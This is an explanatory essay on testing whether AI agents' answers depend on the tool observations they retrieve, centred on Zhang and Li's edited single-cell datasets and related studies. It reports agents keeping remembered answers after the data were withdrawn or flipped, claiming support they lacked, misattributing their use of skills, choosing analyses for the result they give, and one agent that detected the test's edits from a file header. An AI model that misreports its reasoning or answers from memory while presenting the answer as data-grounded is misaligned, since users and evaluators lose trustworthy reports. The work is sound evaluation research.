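# Testing whether AI agents' decisions depend on the observations they retrieve

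## What it means for a decision to depend on an observation

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools. The model writes an action, such as a search query, a database lookup or code. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the action and returns the result, called an observation. The model reads the observation and writes its next action, repeating these steps until it gives an answer or does something with consequences, such as issuing a refund. This lets the agent check facts instead of answering from memory, but it can also retrieve evidence and then decide exactly as it would have without it.

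In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked agents a multiple-choice question about which of four genes researchers had used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. They also gave the agents the study's data file, which records gene activity cell by cell. Before one set of runs, they deleted the correct answer, PECAM1, from every part of the file. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 opened the file and wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list". It still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

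The agent correctly answered PECAM1, but the answer cannot have come from a measurement of PECAM1, because the file no longer contained one. The agent could have used background knowledge instead, since the other three options are well-known markers of other cell types and anyone who knows the relevant biology could pick PECAM1 without opening the file.

### The agent loop

A little notation helps here. Write x for the task. The model reads x and writes a first action, u1. The harness runs u1 against a file, a website or a database and returns an observation, o1. The model now has x, u1 and o1 in front of it and writes u2, which brings back o2, and so on. After n rounds the model stops calling tools and commits to a final answer or decision, a:

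a = π(x, u1, o1, ..., un, on)

The symbol π (the "policy") stands for the whole agent. In its formal account of scientific agents, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) splits π into a model part and a harness part, and places the tools outside π, in the environment. So π includes how the agent uses a tool's output, but not the output itself. Most models pick their words with some randomness, so in practice π gives each possible decision a probability.

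In the tendon case, x is the question with its four options, the actions are snippets of code that open and search the file, one observation shows that PECAM1 is missing, and a is PECAM1.

The data can enter this formula only through the observations. But π also includes everything the model learned in training, and x may contain hints, such as a short list of options to rule out. Prior knowledge is therefore a second route to the answer. Zhang and Li's Claude agents answered 83% of their single-cell questions correctly with no data. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) isolates this route by keeping the loop running while the environment returns no evidence, leaving the agent with only its own knowledge. The formula also allows π to ignore the observations it receives.

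### Calling, seeing, mentioning, depending

Four claims about an agent are easy to confuse: that it called a tool, that the text it got back contained the relevant information (called *exposure*), that its reasoning mentions the information, and that its decision depends on the information. None of the first three proves the last, though people often offer one of them as proof.

An agent can call a tool without seeing all the evidence it retrieves. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han, whose tool-call logs show agents answering without reading the passages their own searches had retrieved, and work by Petrova and colleagues, whose agents rarely asked for the rest of an over-long tool response. In such runs, the decisive sentence never reached the model, even though the log contains a search, and perhaps a good one.

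An agent may receive an observation and still not act on it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' environments. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital chores such as managing email and calendars, they added a command whose help text stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". gpt-oss-120b received that help text in nearly every run but almost never called the command.

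Mention and dependence come apart in both directions. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, studied "skills", which are written procedures that a developer supplies to an agent. A skill arrives with the task and not from a tool, but the logic carries over. They ran each problem with and without the skill, compared the two answers, and only then asked the agent whether it had used the skill. Sometimes the skill changed the answer and the agent did not credit it, which they call silent uptake. Sometimes the agent credited a skill whose removal changed nothing, which they call performative use. (Written reasoning that misstates the causes of a decision is a larger subject, and a later section takes it up.)

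### A counterfactual definition

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The agent looks up whether the charge is eligible, the lookup returns "eligible", and the agent pays. To find out whether the payment depended on the lookup, we can ask what the agent would have done if the lookup had returned "not eligible". The payment depended on the lookup if the agent would have refused the refund, but not if it would have paid anyway, even though the log shows that it checked.

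Philosophers have worked on this idea for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives David Lewis's definition from 1973: where two distinct events both happened, the second causally depends on the first if it would not have happened without the first. Lewis later added a version for chancy processes, in which the second event need only have been much less likely. Agents are chancy, so the probabilistic version is the one to adapt. Take a run up to step i, replace the observation oi with some alternative oi′, and let the agent carry on from there. The decision depends on oi, relative to that alternative, if

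P(a | x, u1, o1, ..., ui, oi) ≠ P(a | x, u1, o1, ..., ui, oi′)

for some decision a, where P takes in everything the agent might do after step i, further tool calls included. The part of the run before step i stays fixed. Lewis's account typically has the same feature: to ask what would have happened without an event, one holds the past constant up to that event and lets the future unfold.

Because P is a probability, one changed answer after one edit is weak evidence that the decision depends on the observation. The agent might have answered differently on a second try with nothing edited, and a test has to allow for that. The formula also needs an alternative observation, and the result can depend on which one is chosen. An agent may refuse to pay when the record reads "not eligible" but pay when the record is missing. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tried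 both kinds of change on tasks of this sort. Agents still acted in about half the runs when a decisive record was unavailable. A record that contradicted the action, tested on a smaller set of cases, produced a larger drop. A claim that a decision depends on a lookup is therefore complete only if it specifies what the lookup might have returned instead.

One event can also cause another without the second depending on the first. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The shot caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second assassin would otherwise have fired. The same thing happens when an agent retrieves the same fact twice. Removing one of two search results that agree leaves the answer unchanged, though the agent may well have used the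 removed result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own measure, since a skill may have altered the computation behind an answer even if deleting the skill leaves the answer unchanged. Finding that a decision does not depend on one observation therefore does not establish that the agent ignored it.

### Why one recorded run cannot establish dependence

It would be convenient to read dependence off the log. Zhang and Li prove that nobody can.

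**Proposition.** For any recorded run on evidence E, consisting of a trajectory and an answer, there are two possible agents that produce exactly this run on E but respond differently to some change in E. An evaluator that sees only the run on E therefore cannot determine whether the answer depends on the evidence.

*Proof.* Suppose the two agents behave identically on E, with the same actions, observations and final answer, but differ on some edited version of E. For example, if the edited version supports another answer, one agent switches to it and the other keeps the old one. An evaluator that is given only the run on E receives the same input for both agents, so it must return the same verdict for both, and that verdict is wrong about one of them.

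One refund agent looks up whether a charge is eligible and pays only if it is. Another does the same lookup and writes the same sentence about eligibility, but pays regardless of the result. When the charge is eligible, their logs are identical, so even a careful reader cannot tell from them which agent's decision depends on the lookup.

The proof simply stipulates that the second agent exists, so it leaves open how often real agents behave that way. Only experiments can answer that, and the tendon question already gives some idea. Zhang and Li ran it sixteen times on the intact file, across five models and three harnesses, and all sixteen runs answered PECAM1. With PECAM1 deleted, all sixteen still chose it, though three flagged that the data could not support an answer. Zhang and Li then restored the gene and swapped its values with those of PAX7 in every cell, so that the data now pointed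 to PAX7. Five runs switched to PAX7 and eleven kept PECAM1, a difference that could not be seen in the sixteen correct answers on the intact file. Opus 5.5 kept PECAM1 every time, although Zhang and Li describe it as having worked through the intact file like a careful analyst.

Hu and colleagues tested the same point statistically. Across 3,600 runs on logic problems, the supplied skill changed the answer in about 34%. They then tried several ways of identifying those runs from single logs. The agent claimed to have used the skill in 95% of runs, but the skill had changed the answer in only about 32% of those. A language model judge flagged 76% of runs, and 31% of its flags were correct. Picking runs at random would have been about as accurate as either method.

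In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions in three layers, from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and holds that purely observational data cannot answer questions about interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a version of this for almost all causal models of a standard type, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts. Pearl adds that even an experiment leaves some questions open, since nobody can see how a patient who received a drug would have fared without it. Testers of AI agents can often get very close to this kind of comparison by restoring the agent to the same point, changing one thing, and running it again, though the model's randomness may also affect the result.

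The proposition concerns evaluators that see one log, so it does not cover someone who can inspect the model's internal computation. A single log can still show that the agent never fetched the evidence, and Lin and colleagues build their benchmark on this. In their example, an agent has to refund a charge, C2, and must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible and that the amount is right. If the agent looked up only a different charge, C1, the refund lacks support, even if the two amounts happen to match and the refund turns out to be permissible. An observation the agent never received cannot have shaped its decision, so a single log can rule out dependence, but it cannot prove it. Lin and colleagues also say that the trajectory does not establish what the model internally relied on.

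### Neglect, justified disregard and over-reliance

Dependence describes only what an agent would do, so a tester needs a standard from outside the run to judge what the agent ought to do. *Observation neglect* occurs when an agent's decision stays the same even though a relevant observation gave good reason to change it.

The agent's choice of PECAM1 in the tendon question need not have been neglect, because the question forced a choice among four options and a sensible student would also have ruled out the other three. But the answer form also asked whether the data supported the answer, and elimination does not excuse the agent for entering partial support when it could have entered "cannot determine".

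An agent can be right to ignore an observation that repeats what earlier results established or that is absurd. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), one doctored search result names "11" as the German chancellor, and an agent is right to ignore it. Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology. They doubt that this explains their results, because most of the runs that kept the original answer despite reversed data never mentioned a conflict. To check for deliberate avoidance, Engländer and colleagues had a language model sort the runs in which an agent saw the planted solution but didn't use it. The model classified no run as one where the agent had rejected the solution as a possible trap. Both checks make neglect a more likely explanation than deliberate rejection, but they don't prove it, because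 they rely on what the agents wrote.

The opposite error is *over-reliance*, where the agent adopts a wrong tool result that it had the means to question. Tools exist to supply what the model doesn't know, so Yang and colleagues' override rate counts adoptions of wrong results only on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. All fourteen of their models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading doctored search results.

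An over-reliant agent's decisions depend heavily on its observations, so a test that checks only whether agents follow the evidence will pass an agent that believes anything a tool returns. If an agent answers PAX7 after reading the tendon file with PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped, it has followed the data, which Zhang and Li count as the right response. By the standard of Yang and colleagues, the same agent has let a corrupted input override an answer it already knew. Whether PAX7 is correct depends on whether the user wants to know what this file shows or which gene marks endothelial cells in people. In the second case PAX7 is wrong, and the agent should report that there is a problem with the file.

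Researchers use several terms for neglect and related failures, but the terms cover different behaviours, so equal rates under two of them can describe quite different agents. Ríos-García and colleagues identify *evidence non-uptake* by labelling each step of a written trace and looking for evidence that connects to nothing later. This method detects only visible use, so an agent that silently took the evidence into account would count as ignoring it. Zhang and Li use *noticing without acting* for a run in which an edit to the data appears in an observation but the answer does not change accordingly, so identifying it requires an edited file. Engländer and colleagues measure the gap between discovery and interaction by comparing how often the planted solution appears in the agent's context with how often a later command refers to it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a related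 failure, in which agents judge a source useless but keep querying it.

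## Editing the data before the run and comparing answers

Since one recorded run cannot show whether an answer depends on the evidence, a tester has to change the evidence and run the agent again. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed this approach for programs whose output is hard to check. For example, swapping two rows in a system of linear equations should not change the solution a program returns. Language model researchers began by hiding part of the input. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another while showing it only the second sentence. It scored 69% on a standard dataset where always giving the most common label scores 34%. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, found that models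 that saw a passage but not the question about it scored above 50% on 14 of 20 tasks in one collection. Such scores describe a whole dataset and don't show how the model reached any one answer, so later researchers edited individual items. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the verdict of film reviews with as few changes as possible, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the originals to 55.7% on the rewrites. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, grouped each test item with slightly altered versions, most of which had a different right answer, and credited a model only if it got the whole group right.

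Zhang and Li applied these ideas to agents that analyse data files. The tendon question comes from their study, published in October 2026, which is the fullest test so far of whether an agent's answers depend on the data.

### Building the edited files

The questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark that asks about the conclusions of published single-cell studies and supplies the studies' data. To grade an agent's response to an edit, a tester must know which answer the data support before and after the edit. Zhang and Li therefore fixed a *reference statistic* for each question in advance, a calculation that the question implies. For each gene listed as an option in the tendon question, they subtracted its average activity in all other cells from its average activity in endothelial cells. The gene with the largest difference is the answer the data support.

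A single statistic of this kind could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of the 22 because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. For one of those four, the data files did not include the gene named in the answer. Dropping these four left 18 questions from 13 studies.

They then made three edited versions of each data file. A *null edit* changes the file, but the data still supports the same answer. Here they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cell barcodes and donors. A *withdrawal* removes the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting the gene in question, removing the patients needed for a comparison, or making the competing cell types equally common. A *flip* makes the data support a different option. For some flips they swapped the values of two genes, for others they moved a gene's activity from one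 cell type to another, and for others they removed cells from one population so that another became the largest.

An edit can fail unnoticed because these files hold several copies of the measurements, including raw counts, and an agent may read any of them. Zhang and Li therefore recomputed the reference statistic on every edited file and on the raw counts. They accepted a version only if the result stayed the same after a null edit, became undecided after a withdrawal, and moved to the intended option after a flip. Without this check, the test could include failed flips, after which an agent might be right to keep its answer.

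The files also had to show no sign of editing. During development, one agent found an old file name in a gzip header, the block of information a compression program writes at the start of a file, and worked out that the data had been swapped. The data format can also hold summaries calculated before the edit, which would still show the original pattern. Zhang and Li passed every file, including the unedited originals, through the same program, which removed the summaries and wrote uniform headers. If they had processed only the edited files, a difference in format could have revealed which files had been edited.

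Each run started in a fresh workspace with the same prompt, no web access and a 40-minute limit. The agent had to give an answer, rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and say whether the data supported the answer. Zhang and Li count an explicit statement that the data do not support an answer as a *flag*. They checked the logs of all 2,944 runs and found no attempts to reach the answer key or anything else outside the workspace.

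Agents sometimes change their answers even when the evidence stays the same, so the study needs a *rerun baseline*, the rate at which two runs on the same intact file disagree. If an agent changes 10% of its answers on a plain rerun, a 10% change after a withdrawal doesn't show that the withdrawal had any effect. The Claude agents' answers agreed 98% of the time between reruns, and also before and after a null edit, which only shuffles and renames. Shuffling and renaming therefore made no measurable difference, and chance can explain only a small part of the changes that followed the other edits.

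Editing the data before the run changes everything the agent can learn from the edited data. This tests whether the answer depends on the data, but it cannot isolate the effect of a single observation. That requires an edit during the run.

### From paired runs to evidence-grounded accuracy

Call the original data E and the three edited versions E0 (null), Ew (withdrawal) and Ef (flip). Write a(E) for the agent's answer on E, c for the benchmark's official answer (the *key*), and c′ for the option that the flipped data support. Three rates describe how an agent responds:

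invariance = P[a(E0) = a(E)]

response to withdrawal = P[a(Ew) ≠ a(E), or the agent flags Ew]

response to a flip = P[a(Ef) = c′]

*Evidence-grounded accuracy* combines the last two with correctness, and requires all of them for the same question:

evidence-grounded accuracy = P[a(E) = c, and (a(Ew) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags Ew), and a(Ef) = c′]

Null edits do not enter this formula, so testers have to report invariance next to it.

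Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 90 right on the intact data. (The numbers are invented.) Its runs on the edited files divide the 90 correct answers like this:

| After the withdrawal | After the flip | Correct answers | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| changes its answer or flags | moves to the new answer | 45 | derived from the data |
| keeps its answer, no flag | moves to the new answer | 18 | elimination |
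| changes its answer or flags | keeps the key | 7 | reacts only when evidence is missing |
| keeps its answer, no flag | keeps the key | 15 | recalled |
| either | picks a third option or gives no answer | 5 | other |

Ordinary accuracy counts every row, which gives 45 + 18 + 7 + 15 + 5 = 90 correct answers out of 100, or 90%. Evidence-grounded accuracy counts only the top row, which gives 45%. The other 45 answers were also correct on the intact file, but if the data had no longer supported them, the agent would still have given them or otherwise failed to give the right alternative.

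The 18 eliminations are a less obvious case. Deleting the evidence for the right option leaves the evidence against the others, so an agent can still reach the right answer by ruling them out. After a flip, it finds evidence for another option and chooses that one. Such an agent uses the data, but it didn't need the evidence that the tester removed. Zhang and Li are careful to say that the labels in the last column describe behaviour. A run that keeps its answer through both edits looks like recall, but nobody has observed the recall itself.

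The test does not penalize prior knowledge. An agent may know that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and still earn full marks, provided its answer changes when the data do. A good score also doesn't prove that the analysis was sound. An agent that guessed at random among four options and never flagged anything would score 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, about 5%, and an agent can respond to withdrawn evidence by switching to another wrong option. A strict version of the score therefore accepts only a flag as a proper response to missing evidence. If 20 of the 45 agents' answers in the top row changed without a flag, the strict score would be 25%.

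A set of edited items can reveal that a model does not follow the right rule, but it can't confirm that the model does, because nobody can try every edit. Gardner and colleagues had already pointed out this limit, which applies here too.

### What the agents did

Zhang and Li tested five models in three harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra ran in Codex CLI, and Sonnet 5 also ran in Biomni, a biomedical agent. They ran each version once in Biomni and three times in each of the other harnesses.

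| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Flags the withdrawal | Follows the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not run | 28% | 67% | 39% |

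Together, the three models in Claude Code scored 95% with the data, only 12 percentage points above the 83% they scored without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

After a withdrawal, these Claude agents still earned 77% of the available credit. The agents had noticed the edit. The median run took 49 seconds instead of 30, mostly because the agent went back to confirm that the gene or group was missing, and average confidence fell from 90 to 69. But the agents said that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of the runs, and in 84% of those they still gave the answer in the key.

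After a flip, an agent has less excuse for giving the original answer, because the file contains evidence for another option. The Claude agents chose that other option in 61% of runs and the original answer in 30%. How often they followed the edit varied widely with the kind of question. When Zhang and Li moved a gene's activity to another cell type, agents followed the edit in 81% of runs. When the question asked which gene was more active in one condition than another, they followed it in 17%, though there were only two such questions.

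Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing, so the result doesn't establish that weaker models pay more attention to data. Under the strict version, all six agents fall to between 17% and 28%. Their ranking is still roughly the reverse of their accuracy ranking, but six agents are too few for that to be statistically significant.

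### Hiding the gene names

An agent might keep its old answer because it cannot do the analysis, or because its prior knowledge overrides the analysis. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and Li took ten questions that named genes and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, such as G21386, in the data, the question, the options and the background text. The measurements stayed the same, and the reference statistic still supported the same option each time.

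Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. They followed flips in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Both GPT models also followed more flips, with Sol rising from 53% to 93% and Terra from 53% to 87%. The models could still recognise one study from its background text, but dropping that question hardly changes the result.

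This is the strongest evidence in the study about the cause of the failures, though another comparison seems to conflict with it. If remembered answers keep agents from following flips, agents should follow fewer flips on questions they can answer without data. But they followed 62% of flips in runs where the no-data answer was right and 57% in the others. This comparison is weak because only three of the 18 questions were hard to answer without data. The agents followed every flip on two of these and none on the third, where a second analysis is defensible.

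Hiding names may remove useful information as well as a competing answer. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compared language models' numerical predictions with real and with anonymous variable names. When the models had only five examples to learn from, real names improved the predictions in 93 of 100 pairings of model and dataset. Without that information, an agent has more reason to look at the numbers. Zhang and Li therefore treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation, but do not claim it is the only one.

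The size of the effect depends on the task. In *LLM-ACES* (2026), a model had to rediscover the equations behind simulated systems from their data. It recovered 17 of 63 equations exactly with the systems' real names, but only 2 with generic labels. The names had evidently supplied many of the answers in that task, whereas the gene questions remained solvable without them. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, found a milder effect when Claude picked the 20 best drug targets from lists of 100 genes. Hiding the names changed an average of 16% of the picks across four cancers, and the change was largest for glioblastoma, where the data separated the candidates least. Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese also warns that the data can reveal a gene's identity even when its name is hidden. For example, a gene with mutations in 42% of colorectal cancers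 is recognisable as KRAS.

Zhang and Li also tested agents on four problems from GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of synthetic genetics data. Because its designers generated the data, a model has no published result to remember. Opus passed 42% of the time, Sonnet 17% and Haiku never. Even so, after a flip, 53% of the Claude agents' answers changed in the way the edit required, relative to their own earlier answers. That is about as consistent as they could be, since reruns on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time. When there is no answer to remember, the agents' main obstacle seems to be their limited skill at analysis.

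Withdrawals on these problems are harder to interpret. For two of the problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the records so that genes and traits no longer matched, and no Claude run flagged that the signal was gone. The agents fitted a model and reported an estimate of no effect. That arguably describes the shuffled data fairly, so the missing flag seems less serious than in the tendon case.

### Why the score rewards ignoring a flip

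A benchmark's answer key is written for the original data, so an agent that reads the flipped tendon file and answers PAX7 gets zero, while an agent that ignores the file and answers PECAM1 gets full marks.

Zhang and Li measure this with a statistic called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen run that followed a flip scored higher than a randomly chosen run that did not, with a tie counted as half. A good evaluator would have an AUC close to 1, and a coin toss would give 0.5. The benchmark score's AUC was 0.11. A run that followed the flip always contradicted the key and scored zero, so it could never score higher than a run that did not. The 0.11 comes entirely from ties with runs that chose a third option and also scored zero.

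The fixed answer key therefore almost guarantees the benchmark's low figure, and any exact-match score with a fixed key would do about as badly. In normal use the key and the data agree, and nobody expects the key to change. The figure still matters for interpreting benchmark scores, because it shows that a score doesn't tell us whether the agent would have responded to different data.

The result for language-model judges was less predictable, because a judge reads the agent's actions and the tool outputs and so could give credit for a sound analysis that contradicts the key. Zhang and Li gave two judges the question, the key, a shortened log and the final answer, without telling them that the data might have changed. The AUC was 0.12 for an Opus 5.5 judge and 0.10 for a GPT-5.6-Sol judge. Both judges, having seen the key, gave lower marks to the agents that had followed the data. They were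 also lenient about missing evidence. One dental question asked what happens in deep tooth decay. After Zhang and Li removed every sample of deep decay, agents in all three harnesses stated that no such sample was present and then named the expected gene, VCAM1, from its known function. Each of these runs got full marks from the benchmark and 7 out of 10 from the Opus judge.

The agents' own reports were more informative. In 84% of the Claude runs that followed a flip, the agent said that the data fully supported its answer, compared with only 13% of the runs that kept the key.

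Zhang and Li tried three repairs, each aimed at a different fault. One added an option to every question saying that the data were insufficient to determine the answer. Agents never chose it on intact data, but chose it in 57% of runs after a withdrawal. Their credit for the old key on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had guessed from memory about a gene missing from the files, but it abstained once the option was available. The option helped much less with flips, where credit for the old key fell only from 30% to 21%. This is expected, since flipped data are sufficient to determine an answer.

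The second repair was to instruct the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis did not support, even if it matched the key. This raised the AUC from 0.12 to 0.83 for the Opus judge and from 0.10 to 0.73 for the GPT judge. The Opus judge's scores did not become noticeably less stable under null edits. That judge also lowered its score for the three VCAM1 answers from 7 to 3, though a judge that fully accounted for the missing evidence might have scored them lower.

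The grader had a different fault on the synthetic problems, where it failed nearly everything. One problem asked for the difference in the strength of a DNA loop between patients and controls. The true value was 2.40, and Opus estimated 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, the true value became −2.40 and Opus answered −1.87. Both estimates fell outside the permitted margin, so Opus scored zero twice, the same as an agent that had ignored the swap. *Transform consistency* corrects for this by applying the known change to the agent's original answer and checking whether the new answer matches. It works only when the edit changes the true value in an exactly known way. It also measures only how the agent's answer changes, so an agent can be perfectly consistent and wrong both times.

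### Distrust, elimination and a small sample

A scientist would probably suspect a file in which PAX7 marked endothelial cells, so it might be unfair to mark an agent down for doing the same. But Zhang and Li give two reasons to doubt that distrust explains the results. Most runs that kept the key never mentioned a conflict. Also, some flips contradict no known biology, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. If distrust were the explanation, agents should have followed these much more often than other flips, but they followed 67% of them, against 61% overall.

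The anonymised questions answer this objection less well than they might seem to. Hiding the names prevents agents from recalling the answer, but it also removes any reason to distrust the data, since nobody can find it odd that G21386 is active in a particular cell type. A careless agent and a rightly sceptical one would therefore both start following the data. The rise from 58% to 93% shows that the agents can read the evidence and that prior knowledge stops them from acting on it, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to rely on that knowledge.

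*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that agents go beyond reasonable scepticism. Yang gave four agents the same synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer, labelling the exposure as alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four agents already thought alcohol was the more likely cause. The correct analysis adjusts only for what happened before the exposure. In one set of records, the exposure was harmful, but adjusting for later events hid the harm. In that set, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the wrong analysis in 66% of vaccine runs and 6% of alcohol runs, and GLM-5.2 preferred it in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs.

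An agent might have honest reasons to analyse vaccines and alcohol differently, but then the difference should persist whatever the data show. Yang also built records in which the exposure had no effect and the same wrong analysis made it look harmful. With these records, GLM-5.2 preferred the wrong analysis in 20% of alcohol runs and in no vaccine runs, and Opus 4.8 never preferred it. GLM-5.2 seems to have chosen its method partly for the result it would give. Yang calls the evidence for this kind of motivated reasoning suggestive, and GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the wrong analysis in either set of records. Yang's tasks and most of the models also differed from Zhang and Li's, so these results cannot settle why a particular agent held on to PECAM1.

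Closer adherence to the evidence is not necessarily better, as Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatments with others, including toxic substances and household objects. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the altered trials and answered confidently, whereas Zhang and Li's agents often did not follow implausible evidence. One plausible reason for the difference is that the models in the medical study had no remembered answer to fall back on, because nobody has published trials of those substances for those conditions. The gene questions in Zhang and Li's study listed the familiar answer as an option.

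Part of the objection still holds, because the measure treats open disagreement poorly. In one flipped file, Zhang and Li moved the activity of RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, into the cone cells. Sonnet found the gene highest in cones, wrote that the column "looks mis-annotated", and gave rods as its answer, based on known biology. A careful colleague might do the same. Evidence-grounded accuracy scores this run zero, just as it would if the agent had never noticed the conflict. Zhang and Li reply that the agents apply such scepticism selectively, to whatever contradicts the expected answer. That may be so, but users would learn more from a score that recorded stated conflicts separately.

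The forced choice may have pushed some agents to the key by elimination, but a run still counted as having reacted if the agent flagged the missing evidence. The format mattered a lot, since adding an insufficient-data option removed more than half of the credit after withdrawals. Elimination cannot justify keeping the key after a flip, when the data support another option. Even if every elimination counted as a proper use of evidence and the withdrawal test were dropped, the Claude agents could score no higher than 61%, the share of runs in which they followed flips. That is far below their 95% accuracy. Agents kept the remaining credit even when they could abstain, mostly on questions about marker genes, where the other options are easy to rule out from general knowledge.

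Zhang and Li used only 18 questions, which they attribute to the time and cost of building and checking each edit by hand. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions. The share of flips followed could plausibly be between 39% and 80% for Opus and between 52% and 91% for Haiku, so the study cannot rank the models. The evidence is stronger for the main findings, that every model kept most of its credit after withdrawals and failed to follow a good share of the flips. Leaving out the two questions that allow a second defensible analysis raises the share of flips followed only from 61% to 65%. The improvement from hiding gene names also persists under resampling, although it is based on only ten questions.

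More runs would not correct for how the questions were selected. All 18 are multiple-choice questions that a single calculation can decide, and 171 of the benchmark's 193 questions did not meet that condition. Agents may depend more on the data when they have no list of familiar options to choose from, or less when a longer analysis gives them more chances to rely on what they already know.

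## Altering a single tool result during the run

To isolate the effect of one tool result, a tester has to change only that result during the run. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, does this. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They replaced a tool result that the rest of the run needed with an altered version and left the earlier history unchanged. The agent then continued from that point with tools that returned unaltered results. This procedure applies the counterfactual definition of dependence, and any later difference comes from the edit or from chance.

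Engineers call this fault injection, and they used it on hardware and software long before AI agents existed. *Tools Fail* (2024) applied it to language models by giving them a calculator that returned wrong numbers without an error message.

Choosing which result to alter is hard because the agent decides which tools to call. A fault in a tool that the agent never calls has no effect, so *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) aimed some faults at tools that appear in the benchmark's reference solution. The fault still never occurred in 226 of 1,920 trials. Kraishan rightly excluded these trials, but the rest are not a random sample, because they include only trials in which the agent's choices led it to the fault.

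### What each edit can reveal

One HotpotQA question asks for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. The lake is in Brown County, Kansas, and the benchmark's answer is 9,984. Suppose an agent has found the county and now opens its page. A tester could alter that result in several ways (the figure of 12,400 is invented):

| Edit | What the agent receives | What the tester can learn |
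|---|---|---|
| Remove | no page on Brown County | whether the agent needed this result |
| Replace | a page that does not give the population | whether the agent copes with irrelevant text |
| Duplicate | the same page twice | whether repetition alone changes its behaviour |
| Make stale | a wrong figure, which the source corrects after the agent has read it | whether the agent checks again before answering |
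| Return an error | a message that the request timed out | whether the agent responds to an open failure |
| Return a plausible wrong value | a page giving the population as 12,400 | whether the agent follows the content or questions it |

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compared the effects of removing, replacing and duplicating a passage on 200 HotpotQA questions. The model, Qwen-3 8B, received five passages at once instead of searching, but the logic of the edits is the same. It answered 58.5% of the questions correctly with the original passages, 28.5% with a passage removed, 27% with one replaced and 58.5% with one duplicated. On one question, removing the Brown County passage changed the model's answer from 9,984 to "Unknown".

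Replacement did about as much harm as removal because the substitute passages supported no answer. In a further test, a random passage and one that closely resembled the original gave identical accuracy. This kind of replacement therefore shows that the model needed the passage, but not that it would have changed its answer if the passage had supported a different one. To show that, the tester needs a flip, such as the page with 12,400. Duplication is close to a null edit, though it still changed which passages the model reported using.

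A tool result can also become outdated after the agent reads it. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes forty tasks in which the agent reads an altered file and the test program then restores the original. The benchmark always grades the final answer against the original text, so the agent must reread the file or otherwise discard what it read to pass. In one condition, the next tool result includes a note that the file has changed. Without the note, an agent has little reason to reread it, so its failure can hardly be called neglect.

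### Four explanations for an unchanged answer

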